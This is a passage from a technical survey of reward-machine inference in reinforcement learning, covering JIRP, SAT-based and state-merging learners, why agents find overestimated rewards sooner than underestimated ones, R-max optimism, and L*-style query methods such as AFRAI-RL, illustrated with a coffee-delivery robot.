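| The agent never stops exploring | Under the coffee-first machine, a robot that always follows its policy never enters the office before it has coffee, so the error stays. |
| Episodes are long enough | With nine-step episodes, the robot in the short run could never complete a second delivery, so nothing would refute the refill machine. |
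| The learner always finds a smallest machine | Hypothesis machines can outgrow the true one, and the limits on their number and on the length of a disagreement no longer apply. |
| Rewards are deterministic | The same labels earn 1 in one episode and 0.9 in another, and no reward machine fits both traces. |
| Labels report everything the reward depends on | If the office accepts only hot coffee and the labels leave out temperature, identical label sequences again earn different rewards. |
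| The agent sees the reward at every step | Where a reward is missing, the learner has nothing to compare with the machine's prediction. |

An agent can fail to explore a path even if its probability of making a random move never reaches zero. Suppose that probability is 1/n in episode n. A path that requires two random moves then has a probability of roughly 1/n² per episode. These probabilities add up to a finite number, so the agent has a nonzero chance of never taking the path.

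Errors in a learned reward machine do less harm when episodes are short. The refill machine is correct for everything the robot can do in nine steps, so its error has no effect until the robot is allowed to run for longer.

The inference step can fail if rewards are noisy or the labels omit something the rewards depend on. When two traces have the same labels but different rewards, the learner can add states forever without finding a machine that fits. If no two traces have exactly the same labels, a machine that fits does exist, but it has to memorise the noise. JIRP timed out in both noisy case studies that Corazza and colleagues ran, and they attribute the timeout in the mining task to JIRP's attempts to infer larger and larger machines. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* warns of the same growth when the agent's beliefs about the labels cannot account for the rewards.

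### Finding a smallest machine

Checking whether a given machine fits the sample is easy, because the learner can run it on every trace. Finding a small machine that fits is much harder. The learner has to decide which prefixes of the traces lead to the same machine state. Two prefixes can share a state only if the sample never contains different rewards for the same continuation. If they share a state, any continuation must lead from both to the same state, so each choice restricts others. Xu and colleagues point out that deciding whether some machine with at most k states fits a sample is NP-complete, which follows from a 1978 result by E. Mark Gold on regular languages. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

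SAT solvers often cope well with such problems in practice. Corazza and colleagues spell out an encoding that extends JIRP's. Without noise, it uses three kinds of variable:

- d(p, ℓ, q) is true if label ℓ takes the machine from state p to state q.
- x(λ, v) is true if the machine is in state v after the label sequence λ.
- o(v, ℓ) is the reward that the machine outputs for label ℓ in state v.

The formula requires the machine to begin in its initial state and to have exactly one next state for each state and label. If x(λ, p) and d(p, ℓ, q) are true, then x(λℓ, q) must be true. If the machine is in state v after λ and the next label ℓ has reward r in the sample, then o(v, ℓ) must equal r.

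For example, the coffee robot's first two counterexamples are the trace coffee, office with rewards 0, 1 and the trace office with reward 0. A one-state machine is in v0 both at the start and after the coffee, so o(v0, office) would have to be both 0 and 1, and the formula has no solution. With two states, the solver can set d(v0, coffee, v1) to true, and then o(v0, office) = 0 and o(v1, office) = 1 satisfy both traces.

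The formula grows with the traces. With three states, each prefix in the sample adds three x variables, and each step adds twelve implications, nine for the transitions and three for the rewards. A single trace of 1,000 steps can therefore add 12,000 implications. Each additional state also makes the search harder.

A learner can start with one state and add more only when necessary because the machine must fit every trace. Parac and colleagues' learner may leave noisy examples unexplained at a penalty, so with this approach it could have stopped at too small a machine and incurred the penalties. They therefore fix a maximum number of states in advance. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) extends the search to the labelling function, using a SAT formula to find it together with the machine's transitions.

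The smallest machine that fits the data isn't always the true one, even when the solver makes no mistakes. In one of Shehab and colleagues' examples, a robot has to stack blocks without passing through a forbidden arrangement. The true machine has four states, but the expert acts at random both after success and after the forbidden arrangement, so its behaviour doesn't distinguish the two. More than 1,000 four-state machines fit the data. With a limit of three states, the solver found only one, apart from renamings. JIRP avoids this problem because it observes rewards, which differ between the two outcomes.

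### Why state merging loses the guarantee

RPNI-RM, the state-merging method from the previous section, runs in polynomial time but does not search for the smallest machine. It never undoes a merge, so an early merge can rule out better ones later.

With the tie rule described earlier, minimal inference finds the correct three-state machine from the coffee robot's four counterexamples, but RPNI-RM infers an incorrect one with four states. It keeps separate states for "no coffee yet", "carrying coffee" and "delivered". No trace distinguishes a robot that has delivered its coffee and re-entered the office from one that has just started, so RPNI-RM merges the two. The resulting machine predicts a second reward for the sequence coffee, office, office, coffee, office. The sample also has no trace in which the robot picks up a second coffee before delivering the first, so that transition goes to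 the sink.

This breaks step 5 of the proof, which relies on no hypothesis machine having more than |A| states. The number of refinements is still limited, because a label sequence in the sample can never contradict a later machine, and only finitely many sequences fit into an episode. But three labels and 1,000 steps allow 3^1000 sequences, or about 10⁴⁷⁷, compared with the ten million candidate machines above. Even after the last refinement, the machine might be wrong on sequences longer than an episode. Xu and colleagues report that, in practice, policies usually still converge to optimal ones.

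State merging finds the smallest machine if the sample is rich enough. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) proves this for its own version, DB-RPNI. The traces must visit every state and transition of the target machine, and whenever two prefixes lead to different states, the sample must contain evidence that those states produce different outputs. The coffee sample meets neither requirement. JIRP stores only traces that contradicted some machine, so its sample won't necessarily become this complete.

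### When the agent cannot see the whole state

JIRP's theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment. Wu and colleagues also drop this assumption. In their example, an agent sees only which of four areas it is in. It has to fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. The reward depends only on whether the agent has been to the toilet before it sits down, so the smallest correct reward machine has two states and doesn't record whether the agent has the key. An agent with this machine predicts every reward correctly but can't tell whether it has the key it needs to open the door from the corridor.

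The same difficulty led Toro Icarte and colleagues to LRM, which searches for one machine that predicts observations. Wu and colleagues instead infer two: a transition machine, which predicts the next observation and tracks the key, and a reward machine, which predicts the reward and tracks the toilet. The policy depends on the current observation and the states of both machines.

They infer the transition machine first and add its state to the observations before inferring the reward machine, so the reward machine doesn't have to account for locked doors. On a 25 by 25 grid with 1,000 recorded episodes, the reward machine had two states with this step and 218 without it. An ordinary Q-learning agent that used the two inferred machines reached the optimal policy. So far the method works only in deterministic environments, which excludes grids like Xu and colleagues', where the robot sometimes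 slips.

### How long inference takes

Wu and colleagues compared DB-RPNI with two methods that translate the problem into a different one, either integer programming or fitting a hidden Markov model. All three worked from traces that a random agent had produced:

| Grid | Traces | DB-RPNI | Integer programming | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 275 | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 104 s |
| 4 × 4 | 500 | 3.9 s | about 5,500 s | over 6,000 s |
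| 5 × 5 | 6,000 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

On the 25 by 25 grid, the full method took about 7 minutes for 1,000 traces and 70 minutes for 10,000. Much of its speed comes from first simplifying the traces, by removing labels that never change the machine's state and inputs whose output is always the same. Without these two steps, inference from 10,000 traces hadn't finished after 48 hours.

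Exact inference can also be fast when the machine is small. In Shehab and colleagues' examples, the SAT solver took between 0.5 and 7 seconds for machines of three or four states. ISA's exact searches for larger automata ran for up to two hours before timing out.

These delays matter if the agent keeps acting while the learner computes, because the agent has only the refuted machine to act on. A robot that makes one move per second would make more than 4,000 moves during a 70-minute inference, and it could use all of them to step in and out of the office. Some methods add further delays on purpose. Parac and colleagues require a minimum number of episodes between updates so that a few noisy episodes don't trigger a change, but this also delays the replacement of a machine that is wrong.

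### What the agent can lose before the limit

The theorem sets no useful limit on the number of episodes before the last refinement or on the reward the agent loses in them. Suppose the agent loses c reward per episode by using a wrong machine, and each episode produces a counterexample with probability p. On average, the agent takes 1/p episodes to find the error and loses c/p reward. The theorem requires only that p is greater than 0. The proof's lower limit on the probability of following a given path of k steps is (ε/n)^k, where n is the number of available moves, multiplied by the probability that the environment makes the required transitions. For the ten-step path that refutes the refill machine, with four moves and ε = 0.1, this is about 10⁻¹⁶ per episode. The real probability is much higher if the policy leads the robot along that path, but the theorem doesn't depend on that.

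The agent also can't tell when it has reached the last machine. A million episodes without a counterexample may mean that the machine is correct, or that its remaining errors lie on paths the agent rarely takes.

The choice of the highest-valued move in each state converges to an optimal policy, but the guarantee requires the robot to keep making random moves forever. In the version of the task with decorations, some of those moves will break one. A lower ε reduces the loss from random moves, and Wu and colleagues, for instance, let ε fall from 0.3 to a minimum of 0.01. But halving ε also makes a path that requires two random moves about four times as rare, so any error at the end of that path lasts about four times as long.

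## Why a reward-seeking agent finds some errors and avoids others

An error lasts longer if the agent rarely takes the path that would expose it, and the policy mostly determines which paths are rare. If the hypothesis machine predicts too much reward for some behaviour, training makes that behaviour more likely, and the agent soon produces a trace that refutes the prediction. Training makes a behaviour less likely when the machine predicts too little reward for it, so the agent exposes that error only by chance, for example through a random move.

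### When a policy stops producing counterexamples

Let V(π) be the expected reward of a policy π in the task, and V_H(π) the expected reward that the hypothesis machine H predicts for it. Suppose the robot follows the policy π that is best according to H, and no episode it can produce this way contradicts H. Then the real and predicted rewards of π agree, so for every other policy π′

V(π) = V_H(π) ≥ V_H(π′)

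If π′ is better than π, then V(π′) > V(π) ≥ V_H(π′), so the machine predicts too little reward for π′. A robot whose policy no longer produces counterexamples can therefore still miss a better policy, but only one that its machine underestimates. The machine may also still overestimate other behaviours, but these errors do no harm, because even the inflated predictions are no higher than the prediction for the robot's current policy.

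If H overestimates the reward for π itself, some episode of π must earn less than H predicts. In a deterministic environment π has only one possible episode, so the robot refutes H the first time it follows π to the end. This applies to an agent that has fully trained on its machine's rewards. In JIRP, the agent also learns from observed rewards, so it is less strongly drawn to rewards the machine overestimates, as described earlier.

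A similar condition appears in the theory of bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) study a learner that knows a finite list of candidate reward functions, one of which is true, and always takes the option that currently looks best. They call a wrong candidate a decoy if it correctly predicts the reward of the option it ranks best, but another option is actually better. If no candidate is a decoy, the learner's total loss grows only logarithmically with time. If one is, then for some starting data the learner has a positive, though possibly tiny, chance of choosing the inferior option forever.

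Slivkins and colleagues extend this to episodic reinforcement learning, with policies in place of options. Their theorem for that setting doesn't cover deterministic reward machines, because it requires every outcome that is possible under one candidate to be possible under all the others. The definition of a decoy still applies, though. A machine is a decoy if it correctly predicts the rewards of its own best policy but assigns too little reward to a policy that is actually better.

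### The mail route

Suppose the robot also earns a reward for bringing mail to the office. The episode now ends at the first delivery, which earns 1 for coffee, 2 for mail and 3 for both. The sample contains two traces. In one, the robot brought coffee to the office and earned 1. In the other, it arrived with nothing and earned 0. The smallest machine that fits these traces has two states. No stored trace contains the label {mail}, so by the tie rule the machine ignores it and predicts 0 for bringing mail to the office.

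The mail lies at the end of a side corridor, six moves off the robot's usual route. At every cell in the corridor, the policy sends the robot back towards the coffee, so each move further in must be random. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and four actions, the robot makes a particular move against its policy with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025. The probability of six such moves in a row is 0.025⁶, or about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per episode. If the robot reaches the mail, it only needs to resume its usual route to arrive at the office with both coffee and mail and earn 3 instead of the predicted 1.

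The robot would need about four billion episodes, on average, to make this detour once. The convergence proof requires only that the probability of the detour isn't zero. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used the same exploration rate in their office grid and trained for 10,000 episodes. In that many episodes, the robot would have a chance of about 1 in 400,000 of making the detour at least once.

An overpaying shortcut lasts an episode or two. If the office is four moves away and the robot's tables overrate an empty-handed visit, the robot follows its policy for all four moves with probability 0.925⁴, or about 73%. Lowering the exploration rate over time, as many methods do, widens the gap:

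| Exploration rate | Four moves that follow the policy | Six particular moves against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 36% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 73% | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 97% | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

These figures are for a trained robot. Right after a refinement resets the tables, all moves look equally good. If the robot breaks ties at random, it makes each move with probability 0.25 and all six with a probability of about 1 in 4,000, a million times higher than before. It may also pass the corridor many times in one long episode. The robot is therefore likely to find the mail early or not at all. Transferring values from one machine to the next, as the optimised version of JIRP does, shortens this early period of random movement.

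Some errors that make the machine give too little reward are easy to find because they lie on the robot's route anyway. If the mail were on the way to the coffee, the robot would pick it up in passing, and its next delivery would refute the machine.

### What the experiments count

Nobody seems to have measured this asymmetry directly for reward machines. Xu and colleagues report how much reward their agents earned but not which kinds of error the agents found. The closest evidence is ISA's count of counterexamples by type, where goal traces are successes that the automaton missed.

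The share of missed successes was only about 1% in the gem task, which requires five steps in a large grid. In the tasks with moving balls, it was 19% when the agent had to touch four colours in order and 26% with three colours. It rose to 32% when only red and green had to come in order and the agent could touch blue at any time, which Furelos-Blanco and colleagues consider the easiest of the three tasks to complete. One would expect this pattern if agents find missed successes mainly by accident.

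But the counts would probably be lopsided even if the agent were not drawn to some errors. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues observe that the number of goal traces roughly matches the number of different routes to success. The learner often needs only one example to learn a route, but many failures to rule out wrong generalisations from that example. Minimal inference also favours simple automata that accept too many traces, so there are more errors that give too much reward for the agent to find. A direct test would plant errors of both kinds in a correct machine and compare how long each lasts under a trained policy and under random moves.

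Recent work on exploration does not resolve this. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) examines exploration bonuses in tasks described by reward machines, but its agent uses a recurrent neural network as its memory, so it has no hypothesis machine to refute. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* does learn a machine, but its guarantee, like JIRP's, holds only in the limit.

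### Overpaying errors that stay hidden

A false reward attracts the robot only after the robot has recorded it in its tables. Suppose RPNI-RM's sink outputs 1, so the machine wrongly predicts endless reward for touching the mail. A robot that has never been down the corridor has no table entry for this reward, so it needs the same six random moves as before to reach the mail. A robot that planned its route on a map would go straight there.

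How soon an agent is drawn to an error also depends on its learning method. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that an agent using QRM without shaping bonuses has to complete the task once, according to its automaton, before any value spreads back through its tables. Their hierarchical method trains a separate policy for each transition of the automaton, so the agent can practise the first steps of a route before it has finished one.

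Correcting an overestimated reward doesn't always change what the robot does. For example, a machine might predict 1.5 for coffee and 0 for mail when the real rewards are 1 and 2. The first coffee delivery refutes the 1.5, and the next machine correctly predicts 1. That is still more than the 0 predicted for mail, so the robot keeps delivering coffee. If the coffee had earned nothing, the robot would have had no predicted reward to pursue and would have gone back to wandering, with a fair chance of reaching the mail. A smaller reward can therefore delay the robot from finding a larger one for longer than no reward would.

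Short episodes made the refill machine harmless, but they can also hide a harmful error by ending before the contradiction appears. Suppose a wrong machine predicts a reward of 10 for visiting four rooms in order, which takes 60 moves, and episodes last 50 moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, the tour looks worth about 5.5 at the start, compared with at most 1 for coffee. The robot's tables don't include the time left, and QRM updates the tables of all machine states at every step, so the robot can learn to value the last room without ever completing the tour. In each episode it starts the tour, receives 0 at every step as predicted, and runs out of time. It never delivers anything and never produces a counterexample. Random moves can't expose the error, because the tour can't be finished within an episode. With long enough episodes, the error would be exposed the first time the robot finished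 the tour.

Errors on unattainable label sequences have no effect until the environment changes. On the floor plan where the robot has to cross a coffee machine to reach the office, both the any-visit machine and the coffee-first machine are correct, provided the first delivery ends the episode. If the robot moves to an ordinary floor plan, the any-visit machine sends it straight to the office, and its first arrival without coffee produces a counterexample. The coffee-first machine makes the robot detour around the office on its way to the coffee, perhaps permanently.

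### Optimism

An agent can use this asymmetry by starting with a model that errs only by overestimating reward. The *R-max* algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) does this. In its initial model, every action in every state earns the highest possible reward and leads to a fictitious state where that reward continues forever. The agent follows the best policy under the model. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the optimistic entry with what it has observed.

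Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, over a suitable number of steps T, either such a policy's average reward is within α of the optimum, or, with probability at least α/R_max, it tries an action not yet marked as known and so learns something. Here R_max is the highest possible reward. The proof relies on an inequality like the one for V and V_H. The optimistic model's estimate of the policy's reward is at least the true optimum, so a policy that meets only familiar situations, where the model is accurate, must earn about that much. The number of entries to learn is polynomial in the size of the problem, so R-max reaches near-optimal reward in a polynomial number of steps. JIRP's theorem gives no comparable limit on the number of steps.

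This guarantee doesn't carry over to learned reward machines, for two reasons:

- Minimal inference isn't optimistic. It fills gaps in the evidence with whatever needs the fewest states, and the tie rule fills them with 0. RPNI-RM's sink could output R_max, which would make the machine optimistic about transitions that no trace has used, but merging states could still create underpaying errors.
- R-max assumes that the agent always recognises the state it is in, whereas an agent with a learned machine has to find out what the machine states are. It could instead be optimistic about every untried label sequence, but there are far too many of those to try.

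*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* combined R-max with learned automata. R-max's optimism applies to untried actions in the states of the current automaton, but it doesn't correct an automaton with too few states.

### The hot stove effect

Organisation theorists described the same asymmetry in people. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argue that individuals and organisations avoid risk and change because learning repeats actions that have succeeded, whereas the usual explanation is their character. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too.

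For example, an option might earn +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average value is 0, the same as doing nothing. A learner who draws −1 on the first try gives up and keeps believing the option is bad, while a learner who draws +1 tries again and corrects the estimate with further draws. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias towards underestimates remains even if the learner chooses a seemingly inferior option less often instead of dropping it.

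The coffee robot is biased in the same direction, but for a different reason. The hot stove effect begins with bad luck in a noisy sample. JIRP's rewards are deterministic, so a single mail delivery would reveal the reward for that delivery. The robot underestimates the mail because its reward machine generalises from traces without any mail.

### Retraining a model on its own policy's data

The closest mathematical parallel comes from control engineering. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that learns how a system moves and plans with the learned model. For each policy π, let c_π be the largest ratio between how often π visits a given state and action and how often the exploration data contains them. If the agent fits its model once and finds the best policy π̂ for it, then for every other policy π′

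J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ½ (c_π̂ + c_π′) K e

Here J is the expected total cost, e is the model's prediction error on the data, and K is a constant. The term c_π̂ can be very large. Where data are scarce, the model may greatly underestimate costs, which draws the policy to those regions.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to refit the model repeatedly to all the data collected so far. Half of each new batch comes from running the current policy and half from a separate source of exploration, such as an expert's demonstrations. The best policy found this way satisfies a bound with c_π′ in place of ½ (c_π̂ + c_π′), where e is now the average error over all rounds. Training on the agent's own data removes c_π̂, the term for its tendency to exploit the model's mistakes. The bound still includes c_π′, the term for good policies that the exploration data don't cover, which Ross and Bagnell call inevitable.

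They tested this on a simulated helicopter learning to hover. An earlier method used an expert's flights only in the first round and its own policy's flights after that. It improved at first and then levelled off, which they attributed to a lack of exploration. Their method, which sampled exploration data in every round, kept improving and eventually outperformed the expert.

The helicopter's agent was given the costs and learned a model of the dynamics, while JIRP uses observed transitions directly and learns a model of the rewards. The bounds therefore don't apply to JIRP, but the two kinds of error behave similarly. JIRP's traces come from its own policy, with few random moves, so it resembles the method that levelled off. A single demonstration of a mail delivery would give the coffee robot the counterexample that it would otherwise need billions of episodes to find.

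### Harm before correction

When a reward machine assigns too much reward to a behavior, the robot corrects the error by acting on it. In the version of the task with decorations, a machine that doesn't account for them may send the robot across one. The decoration breaks, the episode ends without a reward, and the next machine is learned with this outcome included. A simulator restores the decoration for the next episode, but in a real office it stays broken, and the new machine can only help the robot avoid breaking the others.

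One accident may not be enough to correct the machine, either. A machine that correctly predicts what happens when the robot hits a decoration on the way to the coffee can still be wrong about hitting one while carrying coffee, because the machine is then in a different state. In ISA's three office tasks, the final automaton depended on an average of 3 to 15 traces in which the robot had broken a decoration. These figures include only accidents that contradicted the automaton at the time, so the robot may have broken many more.

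Such damage doesn't affect JIRP's convergence theorem because every episode restarts from the same initial state. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that, without a reset, a learner without prior knowledge cannot know to avoid a first action that leads to a state of very low value. They therefore judge a policy by its value from the worst starting state and consider their results mainly interesting for environments where the agent can reach any state from any other. Optimism makes the problem worse because it draws the agent to whatever it hasn't tried, including actions it cannot undo.

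Predicting too little reward can even prevent harm. If a reward machine wrongly predicts no reward for any route past the decorations, the robot stays away from them, though it has to walk further. Correcting this error by trial would put the decorations at risk. When a mistake is irreversible, the agent needs to get the information before it acts, for example by asking someone who knows the task.

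## Searching for counterexamples instead of waiting for them

The coffee robot would need billions of episodes to find the mail, because its hypothesis machine gives it no reason to look. An agent can find counterexamples sooner by deliberately trying label sequences for which its machine predicts no reward. The main methods for this build on L*, Angluin's algorithm for learning from a teacher's answers.

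### L* in the coffee task

The learner stores the answers in a table, with a row for each prefix (a label sequence that leads to some state of the unknown machine) and a column for each suffix (a continuation that helps tell states apart). It fills each cell with the answer to a membership query on the prefix followed by the suffix. Angluin's original algorithm learns machines that accept or reject words, so the answers are yes or no. *Output-decomposed Learning of Mealy Machines* (2024) gives the definitions for machines that output a value at every step, as reward machines do.

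Suppose a teacher knows the coffee task, and the learner leaves out empty labels. The table shows the last reward of each sequence:

| Prefix | then coffee | then office | then coffee, office |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| coffee, coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| coffee, office | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner begins without the last column and proceeds as follows:

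1. Its only state is the empty prefix. It asks what coffee and office earn at the start and after each single label. The row for coffee is 0, 1, which matches no state. A table is closed if every one-label extension of a state has the same row as some state, so this table isn't closed. The learner makes coffee a second state and adds rows for its extensions.
2. The table is now closed. The row for coffee, office is the same as the row for the empty prefix, so the learner infers that a delivery leads back to the start. This is the refill machine.
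3. The learner asks an equivalence query. The teacher answers with the counterexample coffee, office, coffee, office, for which the machine predicts a second reward.
4. The learner makes every prefix of the counterexample a row and extends each by one label. The empty prefix and coffee, office still have equal rows, but after one more coffee their rows differ. A table is consistent if prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after any further label, so this one isn't. The learner separates the two prefixes by adding the suffix coffee, office as a new column.
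5. The table now has three different rows, which are the three states of the correct machine. (The six rows not shown all begin with coffee, office and contain only zeros.)

The learner needed one counterexample, compared with four for JIRP's minimal inference. It never proposed the any-visit machine, because it queried an office visit without coffee before proposing any machine. It also used queries to determine the transitions that minimal inference had left to the tie rule. For example, the sequence office, coffee, office earns a reward of 1 at the end, which rules out the coffee-first machine.

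Each counterexample adds at least one state, so the learner proposes at most n − 1 wrong machines for a task that needs n states. It reads each machine off the table, so it doesn't need a SAT solver. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026) describe a common optimization due to Rivest and Schapire in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*. The learner uses binary search over the counterexample to find one useful suffix, and adds only that suffix to the table. In the coffee task, this leaves seven rows instead of eleven.

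### Asking the environment

A robot has no such teacher. It can find out what reward the sequence "office, coffee, office" earns only by producing it, and it controls the labels only through its moves. It has to find both places, reach the office without touching a coffee machine first, and avoid slipping onto the wrong cell. The sequence is impossible on the floor plan where every route to the office crosses a coffee machine, but a robot that keeps failing can't tell whether the sequence is impossible or just difficult.

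The robot can't get a definite yes to an equivalence query either. It can only keep acting until a reward contradicts its machine.

### AFRAI-RL

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, train the agent to produce the sequences that L* asks about. Their algorithm, AFRAI-RL, asks yes-or-no questions about labels and rewards together, such as whether office, coffee, office earns 0, 0, 1. It starts from a counterexample found by random exploration and then works like this:

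1. For each membership query, it first checks whether a stored trace already contains the answer.
2. If not, it builds a temporary machine for the query. This query machine pays 1 each time the next label in the queried sequence occurs, and 0 otherwise.
3. The agent runs episodes and trains a separate set of tables on these payments, so it learns to produce the sequence whether or not the task rewards it.
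4. If a trace begins with the queried labels and rewards, the answer is yes. If it shows the same labels with a different reward, the answer is no.
5. If neither happens within C episodes, the algorithm records "no" and puts the query on a list. Xu, Wu and colleagues set C to 500.
6. Once the table is closed and consistent, the algorithm builds a hypothesis machine, and the agent trains its ordinary tables on it until a reward contradicts it. This training is the equivalence query.
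7. If any later trace begins with a sequence on the list, the algorithm changes that answer to yes and checks the table again.

AFRAI-RL has the same convergence guarantee as JIRP and requires the same enormous episode length. The proof depends on step 7, because only a later correction can undo a "no" that the agent recorded for lack of time.

### A provisional "no" can create an error

Suppose the short way to the office leads through a doorway with a coffee machine, and the only other way is a long detour. The learner queries the sequence office, coffee, office. The query machine stays in its current state when any other label occurs, so a robot that takes the short way still collects all three rewards. But its trace begins with coffee and doesn't answer the query, so after 500 episodes the answer may well be "no". The robot is exploiting the query machine, and no counterexample will ever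 correct that machine, because AFRAI-RL built it by hand and doesn't revise it.

In the table above, this "no" changes the last entry in the office row from 1 to 0. The row then matches the one for coffee, office, so the learner treats an early office visit as leading to the state from which no reward follows, which produces the coffee-first machine. AFRAI-RL's table holds yes-or-no answers, but its hypothesis machine outputs 0 wherever the table has no "yes", with much the same effect. A provisional "no" therefore tends to make the machine give too little reward. The robot trained on that machine has less reason to enter the office early, so it rarely produces the trace that would correct the answer.

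The limit of 500 episodes matters in the mail example too. L* queries every label after every known state, so it queries the mail even though no trace contains it. If the query tables start blank, the robot has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of making the six moves down the side corridor each time it passes. With one pass per episode, it has about an 11% chance of reaching the mail within 500 episodes. That is far better than the trained JIRP robot's chance, but the most likely result is still a false "no". Each further query that begins with mail gives the robot another 500 episodes. Once it has reached the mail, it learns the route from the query machine's reward.

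*Learning Minimal Deterministic Automata from Inexperienced Teachers* (2012) lists some reasons a query may go unanswered: part of the target may be unspecified or unobservable, or finding the answer may take too many resources. Instead of guessing, the learner can put a question mark in its table of answers. In *Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher* (Moeller, Wiener and colleagues, 2023), a solver then helps fill in the missing answers.

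With a question mark, the office row would be 0, 0, ?. It is compatible with both the start state's row, 0, 0, 1, and the delivered state's row, 0, 0, 0, although those two are incompatible with each other, so the learner can no longer read a unique machine off the table. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) points out that finding a smallest machine becomes NP-hard again, so L* loses one of its main advantages over minimal inference. In return, the question marks show which of the learner's predictions are guesses. The learner could guess optimistically and treat an early office visit as harmless, much as R-max does, but AFRAI-RL doesn't do this.

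### Experiments with AFRAI-RL

Xu, Wu and colleagues compared AFRAI-RL with three methods that don't make queries: JIRP with a SAT solver, LRM, and PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning method. PPO has no memory of its own, so they gave it a history of states. In each task the agent had to visit places in a fixed order, and they ran each method ten times. The letters stand for locations in the office grid.

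| Task | Steps per episode | Steps available | AFRAI-RL converged after | JIRP converged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office: a, b, a, c | 200 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | not converged |
| Office: b, c, a, b, c, a | 800 | 2,000,000 | 1,800,000 | not converged |
| Office: c, b, a, b, c, a | 800 | 6,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Hammer: string, stone, iron, stone, workbench | 400 | 400,000 | 190,000 | not converged |
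| Spear: string, stone, wood, string, workbench | 400 | 250,000 | 170,000 | not converged |

In the averaged results, LRM and PPO hadn't converged to an optimal policy by the end of training in any of the tasks. JIRP hadn't converged in the second office task either, but training stopped only 200,000 steps after AFRAI-RL converged, so JIRP may have been close behind or far off. Only the third office task, which had the longest training, allows a direct comparison with JIRP, and AFRAI-RL's gain there was small. Xu, Wu and colleagues write that their method converges 88.8% faster at worst, but that figure seems to be the ratio of 4.0 to 4.5 million steps, which means about 11% fewer steps.

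The results also give little evidence about provisional answers. A query that times out after 500 full episodes takes 200,000 steps in the crafting tasks, more than AFRAI-RL needed to solve either of them. If the totals include the steps spent on queries, no query in those tasks can have timed out before the agent converged, and at most two, four and ten can have done so in the three office tasks.

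All five tasks test whether an agent can learn a long sequence, but each has only one route to the reward, with no better alternative like the mail. They therefore can't show whether an agent would settle for a small reward under a machine that sets rewards too low.

### Producing sequences by trial or by planning

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, by Gaon and Brafman, shows that it matters a lot whether the agent can answer its queries. Their agent performs the actions in a query one after another, without training towards the queried sequence. If the environment deviates from the sequence, the agent explores for the rest of the episode. For equivalence queries, it first searches all its stored traces for a counterexample, including traces that agreed with earlier machines.

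Gaon and Brafman prove convergence for an agent that keeps trying until it has produced each queried sequence. Their implementation stops after k attempts and marks the sequence as unrewarded, so the proof doesn't cover the implementation.

They first tested the agent on bandits whose reward depends on the order of choices, such as choosing arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. The agent can choose any sequence of arms at any time, so it can answer a membership query on the first attempt. L* did much better here than EDSM, a state-merging method related to RPNI-RM. Ordinary Q-learning and R-max earned nothing, because their best policy was to choose the same arm forever.

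The other environment was a 5 by 5 grid with stains to clean and fruit to pick up. Moves went in the intended direction only 60% of the time, so the chance of ten intended moves in a row was about 0.6%. When the robot was rewarded for picking fruit only after cleaning all the stains, R-max with L* made no significant progress in 25 million steps, while R-max with EDSM came close to the optimum after about 8 million. Gaon and Brafman attribute L*'s failure to sparse traces, which made a poor teacher and led it to learn a large automaton that overfitted the map. L* succeeded when the reward depended only on the previous two moves, where EDSM got stuck on a worse policy.

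An agent that knows how the environment behaves can plan instead. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues assume that the agent knows all transition probabilities but not the rewards. For each query, a model checker, a program that analyses every possible run of a system, computes the strategy that produces the sequence in the fewest steps on average. It can also find the strategy most likely to succeed. If that strategy succeeds with probability α per attempt, the agent succeeds within n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, 44 attempts are enough for 99%. If α is 0, the sequence is impossible and its reward doesn't matter. AFRAI-RL can never reach this conclusion.

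Rens and colleagues also detect errors in which the machine gives too little reward. A domain expert names a value that the agent should be able to achieve, which must not exceed the true optimum. If the best policy under the hypothesis machine has a lower predicted value than this, the machine must be underestimating some policy. The agent then stops following its own policy and acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Rens and colleagues prove that the agent almost surely ends up with a machine whose best policy has at least the expert's value.

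For the coffee robot, an expert might know that an episode can earn a reward of 3. A machine that ignores the mail predicts at most 1, so the robot would go back to random moves and be much more likely to pass down the mail corridor. But the expert's value shows only that some reward is missing, not where to find it. If the expert sets the value too low, at 1, the robot never looks for the mail, and if the expert sets it too high, at 4, the robot never stops searching.

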